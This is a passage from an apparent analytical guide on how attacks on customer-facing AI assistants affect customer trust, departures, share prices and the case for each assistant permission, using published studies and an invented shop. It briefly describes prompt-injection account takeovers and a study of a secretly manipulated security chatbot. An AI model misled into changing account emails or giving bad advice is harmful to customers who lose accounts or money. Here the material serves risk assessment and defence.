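- Willingness to use the component again means choosing the assistant over a person next time.
- Willingness to stay is the intention to keep buying from the company.
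- Actual behaviour is how many customers use the assistant and how many leave.

Customers' ratings of an AI assistant, their willingness to use it, and their purchases from the business can change separately. A customer might rate a shoe shop's AI assistant 1 out of 5 and insist on talking to a person from then on, but keep buying shoes there for years.

Surveys are the quickest way to measure trust, but they tend to overstate how many customers will leave. Saying you will leave is easy, whereas leaving means finding another shop. Angry customers are also more likely to reply. Suppose the invented shop writes to 2,000 customers after an attack and 200 reply, 60 of whom say they will leave. That is 30% of those who replied but only 3% of those contacted, and some of the 60 would have left anyway. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022), a study of data breaches, notes that consumers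 tend to do nothing after a breach notice, contrary to what the public believes.

A survey can also find that customers trust a product more than they should. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, gave 15 people security tasks and a chatbot that the researchers had secretly manipulated to give some wrong advice. Trust in the chatbot was related to how familiar the task was and how confident people were in their own judgement. Fifteen participants are too few to show how often people follow bad advice, but customers who haven't noticed an attack will presumably report no problems.

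### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and forecast how well business students had done. Before the main task, one group saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true results. Another group made its own forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

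The model was the better choice in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and nearly twice as large in forecasts about airline traffic. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. In three of the four experiments that tested this, even people who had watched the model beat the human were less likely to choose it.

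In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among participants who had seen only the model's results. The difference was much smaller in another experiment, where the averages were 3.40 and 3.34. Seeing a human's mistakes reduced confidence in the human in only one of four experiments.

An AI's mistakes probably damage customers' trust more when the task is easy for a person. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study in which people assumed that whatever is hard for a human is hard for an AI, and so read too much into an AI's failure at something humans find easy. Comparing two email addresses is very easy for a person, so the Instagram takeovers could make people doubt everything else the assistant does.

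### Whether customers blame the company

Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people would rely on an algorithm again. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, studied what people thought of the company that had used the algorithm, and their findings were more reassuring.

In one of Srinivasan and Abi's experiments, 403 people read about an investment company. They rated the company 3.63 on average when an employee's error had lost customers money, and 4.55 when an algorithm had made the error. Without an error, the ratings were 5.31 and 5.55, too close to count as different. In another experiment, a fault interrupted 177 students during an online task. Of those who read that an algorithm was responsible, 64.3% were willing to repeat the task, compared with 42.1% of those who read that a person was. Srinivasan and Abi attribute these results to people seeing algorithms as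 less capable of intention and so blaming them less.

The two sets of results are compatible. A customer can forgive the shop and still refuse to use its assistant.

But the leniency disappeared when the algorithm seemed more human. The table shows average ratings of the company after an error:

| What made the algorithm seem more human | Ordinary algorithm | More human algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
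| It had a name, Charles | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| It learned from past data | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| It worked with the customer to choose clothes | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| It judged applicants' personalities instead of their test scores | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |

In the last row people judged the algorithm more harshly than a person who had made the same error. (The figures for a person in the last two rows are for the same kind of task as the more human algorithm.)

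A typical AI shop assistant learns from data, holds a conversation and often has a name, so its operator shouldn't expect much leniency from customers. The study participants mostly read short descriptions of failures that hadn't affected them, and customers who are harmed may well be angrier.

### Victim or culprit

When a company is attacked, customers can blame someone else. In *Strategizing Responses to Data Breaches*, Nikkhah and Grover (2024) examined how much this matters, using a survey experiment with 849 people and company data on 307 real breaches between 2006 and 2022. They started from the theory that people judge a company in a crisis by how responsible for the crisis it seems. Customers' reactions depended on whether the cause lay inside the company and whether the company could have controlled it, but investors' reactions did not.

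Customers can have reason to see a company as both the victim of an attack and at fault for it. In the Instagram takeovers, the attackers were outsiders, but Meta could have prevented the harm by checking an address properly. Many prompt injection cases probably look similar to customers, because "someone asked the chatbot and it agreed" sounds preventable even if the technical cause was obscure.

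A direct test would show people the same harmful answer from an assistant, telling some that it was an ordinary error and others that an attacker caused it. No such experiment seems to have appeared for customer-facing AI, and its result is hard to guess. Customers would put some of the blame on the attacker, but they might also find an attack more frightening than a mistake, since the attacker could come back.

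### Distrust that spreads to other AI products

A company can also lose trust because of someone else's failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people, mostly about government services. In the first, 205 people read a news story about the state of Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's hours of care, a decision made by an algorithm in one version and by a person in the other. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm or a person in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation (the typical spread of answers). In most of the other experiments, the gap was between a third and two thirds of a standard deviation.

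The main comparisons lacked a group that read about no failure, so the gap might exist because people expect more errors from algorithms, whatever they have just read. To address this, Longoni and colleagues told participants in some experiments that 35% to 40% of such calculations are wrong anyway, and the gap remained.

The proposed explanation is that people think of AI systems as much alike. When participants read that the systems came from different contractors and had little in common, the gap almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45). Human oversight also lowered the expected chance of error, from 5.39 for an algorithm that made the final decision to 4.30 for one that assisted a person.

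A further experiment with 299 people compared how much distrust spreads from one algorithm, person or brand to another. It spread most between algorithms, with a rating of 5.14, compared with 4.46 between people and 4.21 between brands. Headlines about "an AI" may therefore harm other companies more than headlines that blame a particular firm.

If this holds for shops, which Longoni and colleagues suggest but didn't test, an operator should expect fewer people to use its assistant after a rival's fails. The operator could explain how its assistant differs, but that is honest only if it does, and shops that bought chat software from the same supplier may share the flaw.

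### How many customers actually leave

Nobody seems to have published a count of customers who left after an attack on an AI component. The nearest evidence comes from data breaches, where most reactions have been small and short-lived.

*Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) studied an Indian food-delivery company that leaked names, email addresses and passwords but no payment details. Digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash, but the difference disappeared within three months. The numbers of customers joining and leaving changed only slightly and briefly. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

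Much larger and more embarrassing breaches followed a similar course. *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* (Molitor) found that a hospitality company's revenue dipped for about two months after a breach of more than 380 million records, then recovered. *When the Data Are Out* (Turjeman and Feinberg, 2024) studied a dating site for people seeking affairs. After the breach, users searched and messaged less and deleted more of their photos, but by the third week there were signs of normal use.

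Stated trust seems to recover as well. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* summarises research on Facebook users whose data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Their trust fell further than other users' did, but the difference had largely disappeared within six months.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no loss of sales after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot in 2014. The breach affected the whole chain, so the researchers couldn't compare affected stores with unaffected ones. Instead, they compared 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles, where customers could easily switch, with 114 that didn't. Over 20 weeks the difference in sales was about zero.

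That finding is weaker than it sounds. The standard error is large enough that sales in the stores with a rival nearby could have fallen by about 16% relative to the others without the study detecting it. The figures for store visits are more precise and make a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison also can't detect a fall in spending or visits if customers of both kinds of store cut back equally.

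*The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) is probably the most useful study for an operator. It compared a retailer's customers whose data had leaked with its other customers. Those whose data had leaked spent less, but they also moved to sales channels that the breach hadn't touched. Customers who had bought more from the retailer before the breach were more forgiving.

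Healthcare is an exception. Medical records, unlike card numbers, are permanent. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* describes research by Ke, Wang and Foutz that found some patients changed provider after a data breach, despite having few alternatives and finding it hard to switch.

These results probably apply to manipulated AI in one respect: customers who dislike one channel will often use another. In the invented shop, more customers would talk to staff, with each conversation costing $4.50 more than one with the assistant, and perhaps few would leave.

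Evidence from data breaches applies less well to attacks that cause customers direct losses. After a breach at a shop, a stolen password may never hurt anyone, and deliveries arrive as before. When an attacker takes over an account or an assistant passes on a thief's phone number, the harm comes through the service itself, and the customer may lose money or years of photographs. Victims could then leave at a much higher rate, even if customers who only read about the attack are barely more likely to leave.

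### What repairs trust

Much of the research on repairing trust in machines concerns robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a detailed explanation of a failure restored more trust than a general acknowledgement, and adding an apology to the explanation restored even more. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. It also reports that repair didn't bring trust back to its earlier level.

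When a robot promised to do better and then failed again, trust fell further than if it had said nothing. An operator that has only retrained its model therefore shouldn't promise that an attack won't work again. If the repair is in code, the operator can make a narrower and more useful promise, such as sending reset links only to the address on file.

According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate. Denial can be worse than no response. If a company truthfully says that its AI worked and another program failed, a customer who has lost an account may hear this as a denial.

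Whether to pay compensation depends on the harm. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review, concludes that an apology and an explanation are enough for minor failures, but severe ones call for compensation and commitments with dates. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites a finding that acknowledgement with an explanation does more for trust and willingness to return than compensation alone, although compensation may satisfy people more at the time. Nikkhah and Grover likewise advise matching the response to the breach instead of always choosing the most expensive one. For the invented shop, this suggests repaying stolen money in full but not giving vouchers to customers who only got a rude answer.

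*Who's Sorry Now* also discusses whether a chatbot's output can count as an apology, since the chatbot arguably has no beliefs or intentions. The shop can avoid the problem by having a named manager write to the victims.

The evidence on human supervision is contradictory. Srinivasan and Abi had 368 people read about a car recall and the manufacturer's plan to prevent another one. When an algorithm had caused the defect, participants rated the company 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more human supervision. Srinivasan and Abi conclude that companies shouldn't publicise human supervision of algorithms, though they accept that such supervision may be what fixes the algorithms. But in Longoni and colleagues' experiment, putting a person in charge of the final decision removed the extra distrust.

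The difference may lie in what the human does. A manager who oversees a car factory's software is remote from the driver, but a person who decides a benefits claim or answers the phone can correct a mistake. An operator that has added human approval to its refunds should tell customers, because they may want to use it. A staffed phone line also gives distrustful customers an alternative to switching to a competitor, much like the unaffected channels in Janakiraman and colleagues' study.

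### Measuring the effect on your own customers

The operator can measure the effect of an attack by comparing affected customers with similar unaffected ones before and after it, a method called difference-in-differences. The steps are:

1. Start with the list of affected customers that the team drew up from the logs after the attack, and settle it before looking at who has left. A list based on complaints would contain too many angry people.
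2. For each one, find several unaffected customers with similar spending, length of membership and use of the assistant in the months before the attack. Attackers may have picked valuable accounts, so a random sample of everyone else won't do.
3. Fix the measures and the period in advance. Six months is reasonable, since the reactions to data breaches faded within about that time, with interim checks after one month and three. "Left" needs a definition too, such as closing the account or buying nothing for the last three months of the period.
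4. Check that the two groups were moving in parallel before the attack. If use of the assistant was already falling in one of them, the comparison will mislead.
5. Subtract the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one.

For a measure such as the share of customers who use the assistant in a month, the effect is

(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

where A is the affected group, B is the unaffected group, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after.

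Suppose attackers changed the email addresses on 2,000 of the invented shop's accounts, and the shop found 20,000 similar customers whom they had left alone. All the results are invented:

| Measure | Affected, before | Affected, after | Unaffected, before | Unaffected, after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant in a month | 30% | 18% | 30% | 29% | −11 points |
| Contacted human staff in a month | 4% | 13% | 4% | 5% | +8 points |
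| Left within six months | – | 7% | – | 5% | +2 points |

The affected group lost 140 customers, but about 100 of them would have left anyway. The attack therefore drove away about 40, worth $1,600 of margin a year. Allowing for chance, the true number is probably between 17 and 63. A company that counted only departures would miss the much larger change in how customers get help.

Victims will call staff to get their accounts back, so the shop should leave contacts about the attack itself out of its figures. It should also exclude anything the attackers did while they controlled an account, and count use of the assistant only on days when it was running. If only 50 customers are affected, an effect of two percentage points is one person, so it makes more sense to phone all 50.

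Unaffected customers may also read about the attack and lose some trust, which makes the measured effect too small. When an attack reaches everyone, as a corrupted system prompt does, there is no unaffected group. Turjeman and Feinberg had this problem because the dating site's users all heard about the breach at once, so they built comparison groups from people who had joined earlier, matched on how their use of the site had developed. The shop could compare customers in their second year with people who were in their second year before the attack, if it adjusts for seasons and sales. Or it could follow Hydari and colleagues and compare customers who have an easy alternative with those who don't.

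To create a comparison group, the shop can randomly vary the parts of its response that don't affect anyone's safety. It shouldn't withhold the warning from some victims, because they need it to protect themselves. It could send half the 2,000 victims a detailed explanation with their apology and the other half a short one, and give a full account to anyone who asks. With 1,000 people in each group, a two-point difference in departures would be slightly too small to distinguish from chance, but an eight-point difference in use of the assistant would be clear.

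## Judging the effect on share price and market position

After an attack on a publicly traded company, investors estimate how many customers will leave and how much the lawsuits and repairs will cost, and the share price usually reflects those estimates within a day or two of the news. The change in price is easy to look up, but it is much harder to tell how much of it the attack caused.

### The event study

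Economists estimate how a share would have moved without the news and subtract that from how it did move. They call this method an event study, and the difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

A return is the daily percentage change in price. The number b measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and a is the share's average return when the market's return is zero. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, such as the 250 trading days ending 50 days before the news, so that the attack can't affect the estimates.

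Suppose a company worth $10 billion falls 3% on the day it announces an attack, while the market falls 1%. With a = 0 and b = 1.2, its shares would have fallen 1.2% without the announcement. The abnormal return is −3% − (−1.2%) = −1.8%, a loss of $180 million in the company's value.

News can leak early, and investors may need time to digest it, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days. If this company's abnormal returns were −0.2% the day before the news, −1.8% on the day and +0.5% the day after, the total would be −1.5%, or $150 million.

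The formula removes only the market's movement, so the $180 million would also include the effect of a weak sales forecast or a new lawsuit on the same day. Meta's fall after the Instagram takeovers has this problem. Share prices also fluctuate when there is no other news. If we assume that the unexplained part of this share's daily movement is typically 1.5%, a fall of 1.8% or more happens on about one trading day in nine.

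Adding an industry index to the formula removes the effect of news that affects the whole industry, but it can also remove part of the effect of the attack. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, point out that the method assumes the event at the company doesn't affect the index. If an attack on one seller of chat software makes investors sell its rivals' shares too, the calculation treats some of the damage as an industry-wide fall. If investors instead buy the rivals' shares because they expect them to gain customers, the calculation overstates the damage.

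### What cyberattacks do to share prices

Because one company's result is so noisy, researchers average over many companies. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, examined 776 news reports of attacks on US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022. Their formula also allowed for differences between the shares of large and small companies, and between shares priced high and low relative to the company's value in its accounts. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the news and −0.30% over three days. Both are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an average so far from zero.

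Over three days, one company lost 28% and another gained 33%. The typical spread around the average was 3.8 percentage points, more than twelve times the average loss. Suppose the invented shop were listed and worth $400 million, ten times its annual margin. The average three-day loss would be $1.2 million, compared with ordinary swings of about $15 million, so the owner would learn almost nothing from the share price.

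Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also report that companies lose $309 million on the day of the news. They calculated this by multiplying the average return by the average company's value, $206 billion. That method is accurate only if large and small companies lose about the same percentage, and they don't seem to. When a widely read news source reported the attack, the smaller half of companies lost 0.79% over three days and the larger half lost 0.06%, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

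Multiplying companies' average percentage loss by their average value can greatly misstate their average dollar loss. In a hypothetical example, one company worth $2 billion loses 0.79%, or $16 million, and another worth $410 billion loses 0.06%, or $246 million. Their average loss is $131 million, but multiplying their average percentage loss, 0.425%, by their average value, $206 billion, gives $876 million, almost seven times the actual average.

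Companies' shares lost more after a first attack (0.79% over three days) than after a repeat attack (0.14%), perhaps because investors had already allowed for the risk after the first one. Over 11 days the average loss for the whole sample was 0.39%, but it was no longer statistically significant. A longer period includes more unrelated news, so this doesn't mean that prices recovered.

Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, doubt that the average effect is significant. They collected their own set of 167 incidents at 73 North American companies, also from 2012 to 2022, and found an average three-day loss of 0.74% to 0.89%, depending on the formula and the sample, which is larger than Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's figure. They then corrected two assumptions that can make such results look more certain than they are.

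One assumption is that a share's price is no jumpier around an attack than on ordinary days. If it is in fact jumpier, a large average can easily arise by chance. The other is that the companies' unexplained movements are independent of each other. If their average correlation is r, the uncertainty of an average over n companies grows by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

Celeny and colleagues found an r of only 0.012, but with 100 companies even this makes the uncertainty about 48% larger.

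Researchers usually call a result significant when the test statistic, roughly the average divided by its uncertainty, is above about 2 or below about −2. In one version of the calculation, it was −2.58 before the corrections, −2.10 after allowing for correlation, and −1.23 after also allowing for increased price volatility. The correlation correction is arguably too strict here, since it matters most when companies suffer on the same days and these incidents were spread over years. That objection doesn't apply to the volatility correction, which made the bigger difference in this version.

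The loss could still be real even though it isn't statistically significant. The corrections made the estimate less certain but didn't change its size. Data breaches alone came with an average loss of about 1.3%, which was significant in some versions of the analysis, while ransomware had no clear effect.

Averaging the older studies doesn't settle the disagreement. Kitzler, Paquet-Clouston and Haslhofer (2025), in *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)*, cite a review of 63 studies with an average loss of 0.95%. But if many of those studies made the same two assumptions, averaging them repeats the mistake. Journals may also be more willing to publish studies that find a fall than studies that find no effect. The long-run evidence conflicts even more. Kitzler and colleagues cite one study that found losses of 15% to 18% in the year after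 a breach and another that found no significant effect over periods of up to five years. Both results are hard to trust because so much else happens to a company in a year.

The average cyberattack probably takes less than 1% off a large listed company's share price, and the effect may be close to zero.

### The 21% figure for AI incidents

In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04% across five US companies that had AI incidents. For a $10 billion company, that would be a loss of $2.1 billion.

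Five companies are too few to estimate the average loss as precisely as 21%. The average would also be 21% if one company lost 85% and the other four lost about 5% each, even though no company's loss would be close to 21%. If the five losses typically differed from each other by 20 percentage points, which is a guess, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from a loss of 46% to a gain of 4%.

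The 21% average fall also looks odd compared with the falls after cyberattacks. The worst three-day fall among Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's 776 reports was 28%, so these five companies would on average have done nearly as badly as the worst case. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that the companies with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow. The incidents may have caused that, or companies already in trouble may have had more incidents, and their shares would then have been falling for other reasons.

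*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) appears to be the largest event study of AI failures, covering 120 events at listed companies. It also found a negative effect on company value, which was stronger for small companies and in more recent years. Inaccurate output did the most harm, followed by safety failures, breaches of privacy and unfairness. With 24 times as many events, this study is far better evidence that AI failures can hurt a share price. But it covers service failures in general and counts ordinary errors together with manipulation. No event study seems to have isolated the effect of manipulation, and there may be too few public cases at listed companies to attempt one.

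Investors may also mark down companies before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, found that in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies with poor ratings for environmental, social and governance practices did 4 percentage points worse than those with good ratings, after allowing for how much each stood to gain from AI. The gap came mainly from the ratings for data privacy and security. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and found consistent evidence that share prices reflected only one category of AI risk, misinformation. A two-week reaction to one product launch is weak evidence of a lasting penalty for poor security, especially as the longer study didn't find one.

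### What investors hear about

A share price can't react to an attack that investors don't know about. US-listed companies must describe their important risks in filings with the securities regulator, the SEC, so investors might learn about AI incidents from those filings.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked how often they do. The team collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the passages about AI into the same 24 types of risk, such as security vulnerabilities or discrimination, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents the company had published suitable filings both before and after, so the researchers could compare them:

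| Did the company's filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Investors learn very little about an incident from a filing that mentions only the type of risk. A company that had warned that its AI "may be vulnerable" would count as having covered a later attack even if it never reported it. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings, and they revised their description of the risk to refer specifically to the incident in only 23 cases (about 1%).

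In its annual report of January 2026, published before the Instagram takeovers, Meta listed "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" as a possible risk. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta added this risk without acknowledging that it had already occurred.

Filings cover technical failures better than most other harms, and they are improving. The share of incidents with no mention of the risk fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26 for cases in which a system broke down, gave false information or came under attack. Companies that only used someone else's AI system had warned of the relevant risk in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that supplied the system. Customers will see an assistant's weaknesses as the operator's risk, but an operator that buys the assistant from a supplier may not.

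Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, found much the same with a stricter test. They followed 307 incidents at 21 companies for a year and searched company filings for a passage that identified the event. They found such a passage for four incidents (1.3%), and for another three a filing mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation. The two studies share one of their databases, so they aren't fully independent. The exceptions included two very expensive failures, neither of which was an attack. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving car unit, Cruise.

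Leaving an incident out of a filing isn't proof of wrongdoing, because companies don't have to report incidents that aren't material. Both studies relied only on what the companies wrote, so neither can measure what the unreported incidents cost.

The event studies cover only attacks that reached the news. An attack that stays secret has an abnormal return of about zero, however much it costs the company, so the averages reflect the publicity about an attack as much as the attack itself. Disclosing the risk in advance may reduce the fall in share price. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiang and others that found smaller falls after AI incidents at companies that had done so, though companies that disclose more may also differ in other ways.

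### Drift

Drift, a chat product for company websites, is probably the clearest case of an AI product that suffered a serious breach and later disappeared. It talked to visitors and passed likely buyers on to sales staff. To do this, it needed each customer to give it an access token for their records, which were often kept in Salesforce. Drift's owner, Salesloft, is privately held, so there is no share price to study.

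The attack went like this:

1. Between March and June 2025 an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company kept its source code.
2. The intruder got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that customers had issued.
3. From 8 to 18 August the attackers used those tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. They searched it for passwords and access keys, which people sometimes paste into support requests.
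4. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens. Google's threat researchers put the number of affected organisations at more than 700.
5. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September.
6. In March 2026 the company announced that it would retire the product.

The attackers used the tokens to open the customers' records directly, without manipulating the chatbot. Tokens that opened fewer records or worked only from Drift's own internet addresses would have limited the damage. The identity company Okta, which also used Drift, said it had restricted which addresses could use its tokens, and that this stopped the attackers.

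The breach may have killed Drift, but the timing and a plausible mechanism don't prove it. Customers whose website chat stops working can't wait long before installing a replacement, and a salesperson trying to win them back would have to explain why they should hand over a new token.

Salesloft's announcement gives product strategy as the reason for dropping Drift, and other facts support that explanation. Salesloft had agreed to merge with Clari, another maker of sales software, and merged companies often drop products that overlap or no longer fit. Drift was also a fairly recent purchase, not Salesloft's original product. But a company that wants to keep its remaining customers has a strong incentive to talk about strategy rather than stolen data.

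A breach and a merger could both contribute to a product's closure. Suppose a chat product brings in $10 million a year and costs $8 million to run (invented figures). Its owner would normally keep it. If a breach drives away a fifth of the revenue, the profit is gone, and a newly merged company with a similar product would readily close it. The owner might have spent money on winning customers back if there had been no merger, or kept the product despite the overlap if the breach hadn't wiped out its profit.

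The breach probably made Drift's retirement more likely or brought it forward, but it would be wrong to count the product's whole value as a cost of the attack. If Drift was already in decline, it may have been heading for retirement anyway. The number of customers who renewed before August 2025 and internal plans from before the theft would help to separate the causes, but neither seems to be public.

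### What keeps customers from switching

A customer who leaves after an attack gives up something certain to reduce a risk. Let p be the yearly chance of harm if the customer stays, q the chance with a rival, L the loss if harm occurs, and S the cost of switching. Over one year, switching makes sense if

(p − q) × L > S

Suppose a customer of the invented shop sees a 2% chance each year of losing $200 there and a 1% chance elsewhere. Leaving saves $2 a year on average. Opening an account at another shop takes a few minutes, so some customers will leave and others won't bother. A business that would need $20,000 of staff time to replace its chat software has to expect a much larger saving before it switches. People don't literally do this calculation, and anger can outweigh it, but the formula helps explain why some companies can keep most of their customers after bad incidents.

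| Affected company or product | Cost of switching | Is security what it sells? | Did rivals depend on the same supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | High: followers, messages and photographs stay behind | No | No, Meta ran its own tool |
| Drift | Moderate: a new product needs connecting to sales records | No, but it held keys to customers' data | Drift was itself the supplier |
| Security companies that used Drift | High: their software runs throughout a customer's business | Yes | Yes, several did |
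| Binance | Low once withdrawals resume | Partly, since it looks after customers' money | No, the AI tool was internal |
| Cylance | Moderate: each computer needs new software | Yes | No |

Size protects a company because a fixed loss is a smaller share of a large company's value, and because a large company usually has other products to sell. Kitzler and colleagues' own study covers 22 crimes against organisations without that protection, which run cryptocurrency services and issue tradable tokens that work rather like shares. In 12 cases the token's price fell significantly, by about 14% on average. That average excludes the other ten cases, so it overstates the fall a typical victim should expect, but it is still many times the loss at an ordinary listed company.

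A reputation for security can make an attack more damaging. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that companies with above-average scores for their data-privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more over three days than those with lower scores, and suggest that investors feel let down. But that extra loss is five times the average loss, which is hard to take at face value, and it comes from a model with many other variables and only 435 of the 776 reports.

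Cylance sold only security products. BlackBerry bought it for $1.4 billion in 2019, the year researchers published the bypass, and agreed in 2024 to sell it for $160 million in cash plus some shares in the buyer. Cylance faced strong competition during those five years, so the bypass may explain very little of the fall in price, though it probably made the products harder to sell.

Customers have less reason to leave a company for a rival that shares its supplier, because p and q are then nearly the same. The organisations that lost data through Drift included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler, some of which compete with each other. A customer who switched from one to another over the theft would have gained nothing. This gave those companies some protection against losing customers to each other, but not to a rival that hadn't used Drift or that, like Okta, had restricted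 its tokens.

By the same reasoning, the invented shop can check whether its main competitors use the same chat supplier. If they do, the shop may lose few customers after an attack on that supplier, though every shop will have to pay for repairs. If only the invented shop uses the supplier, its customers can switch to a safer competitor.

### Whether rivals gain

There is little direct evidence that rivals gain customers after an attack, and none that concerns manipulated AI, but studies of data breaches offer hints. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues cite research in which banks lost deposits after a breach and other companies lost a good deal of their sales. The deposits presumably went to other banks, but one company's losses don't show who benefited. The Home Depot study found no sign of customers switching to Lowe's, although it could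 have missed a moderate loss of sales.

Investors don't seem to expect rivals to gain much either. Durongkadej and colleagues found that AI incidents at the five companies they studied coincided with a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry, or $13 million for a $10 billion competitor. With so few incidents, a figure that small could easily be due to chance. Maréchal and colleagues also cite a study in which rivals' shares saw more trading and uncertainty after a cyberattack, perhaps because investors worried that those rivals could be attacked next. That would match the experiments in which one AI system's failure made people distrust others, and it would offset some of what a rival gains from new customers.

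Competition may work more strongly through contracts when the customer is a business. In April 2025, four months before the Drift theft, JPMorgan Chase's security chief, Patrick Opet, published an open letter asking software suppliers to put security ahead of new features. He warned specifically about outside services that connect to a company's systems through access tokens. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial companies to include security terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. Contracts for important services must also include rights to inspect the supplier. A supplier that can't meet the terms loses the sale.

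A count of departing customers leaves out the new contracts a business fails to win after an attack. Suppose a chat supplier bids for 40 contracts a year worth $50,000 each and wins ten (invented figures). If it wins only eight after an attack, it loses $100,000 a year in new business, even if every existing customer stays. With so few bids, a drop from ten to eight could easily be luck. The supplier will learn more by asking the buyers who turned it down whether security was the reason and which competitor they chose.

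## Working out whether the product still pays

An AI component pays if it brings in or saves more than it costs, counting attacks among the costs. For one month the calculation is

value = savings + extra revenue − running cost − defence cost − routine losses − (chance of a large loss × its size)

An operator can estimate routine losses from its own records because they happen in most months. A large loss may not happen for years, so it is hard to estimate, and an operator can easily leave it out of the calculation.

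In the invented shop, suppose that 20% of the 50 monthly attacks succeed. That is far above the 1% limit in the shop's release test, to allow for attackers who adapt. Routine losses are then

50 × 20% × $200 = $2,000

For the large loss, suppose someone finds a way to take over accounts through the assistant, and the method spreads as it did in the Instagram case. Attackers make 5,000 attempts, 80% succeed, and each stolen account costs the shop $1,000 in fraudulent orders, repayments and staff time:

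5,000 × 80% × $1,000 = $4 million

If 2% of customers also leave, the shop loses another $800,000 of yearly margin, for a total of $4.8 million. The studies of data breaches mostly found smaller effects, but those customers hadn't lost their accounts. Suppose the chance of this happening in any month is 2%, which is a guess.

| Invented shop, one month | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff cost avoided | $2,500,000 |
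| Extra revenue | $0 |
| Running cost | −$250,000 |
| New defences | $0 |
| Routine losses | −$2,000 |
| 2% chance of losing $4.8 million | −$96,000 |
| Value | $2,152,000 |

Extra revenue is counted as zero because the shop has no evidence that the assistant increases sales. The shop could test this by offering the assistant to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves buy.

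The assistant is clearly worth having, because the chance of the large loss would have to reach about 47% a month to cancel out its benefit. But judged by the same total, almost any permission would seem justified, however dangerous, because the savings from harmless questions about parcels cover the losses from everything else.

### The value of one permission

The shop therefore needs to repeat the calculation for each permission. Account recovery makes up 2% of conversations. Without that permission, staff would handle another 10,000 conversations a month at an extra $4.50 each, so the permission saves $45,000. It also creates the entire risk of the $4.8 million loss. If p is the monthly chance of that loss, removing the permission pays when

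p × $4,800,000 > $45,000

which means p above about 0.9%, or once in nine years. At the assumed 2%, the permission loses the shop $51,000 a month, even though the product as a whole makes more than $2 million. (This assumes that attackers can't fool the staff instead. If they sometimes can, only the difference between the two risks counts.)

The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

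| Change to the assumptions | Large loss | Monthly saving | Remove the permission if the loss happens more often than once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.8 million | $45,000 | 9 years |
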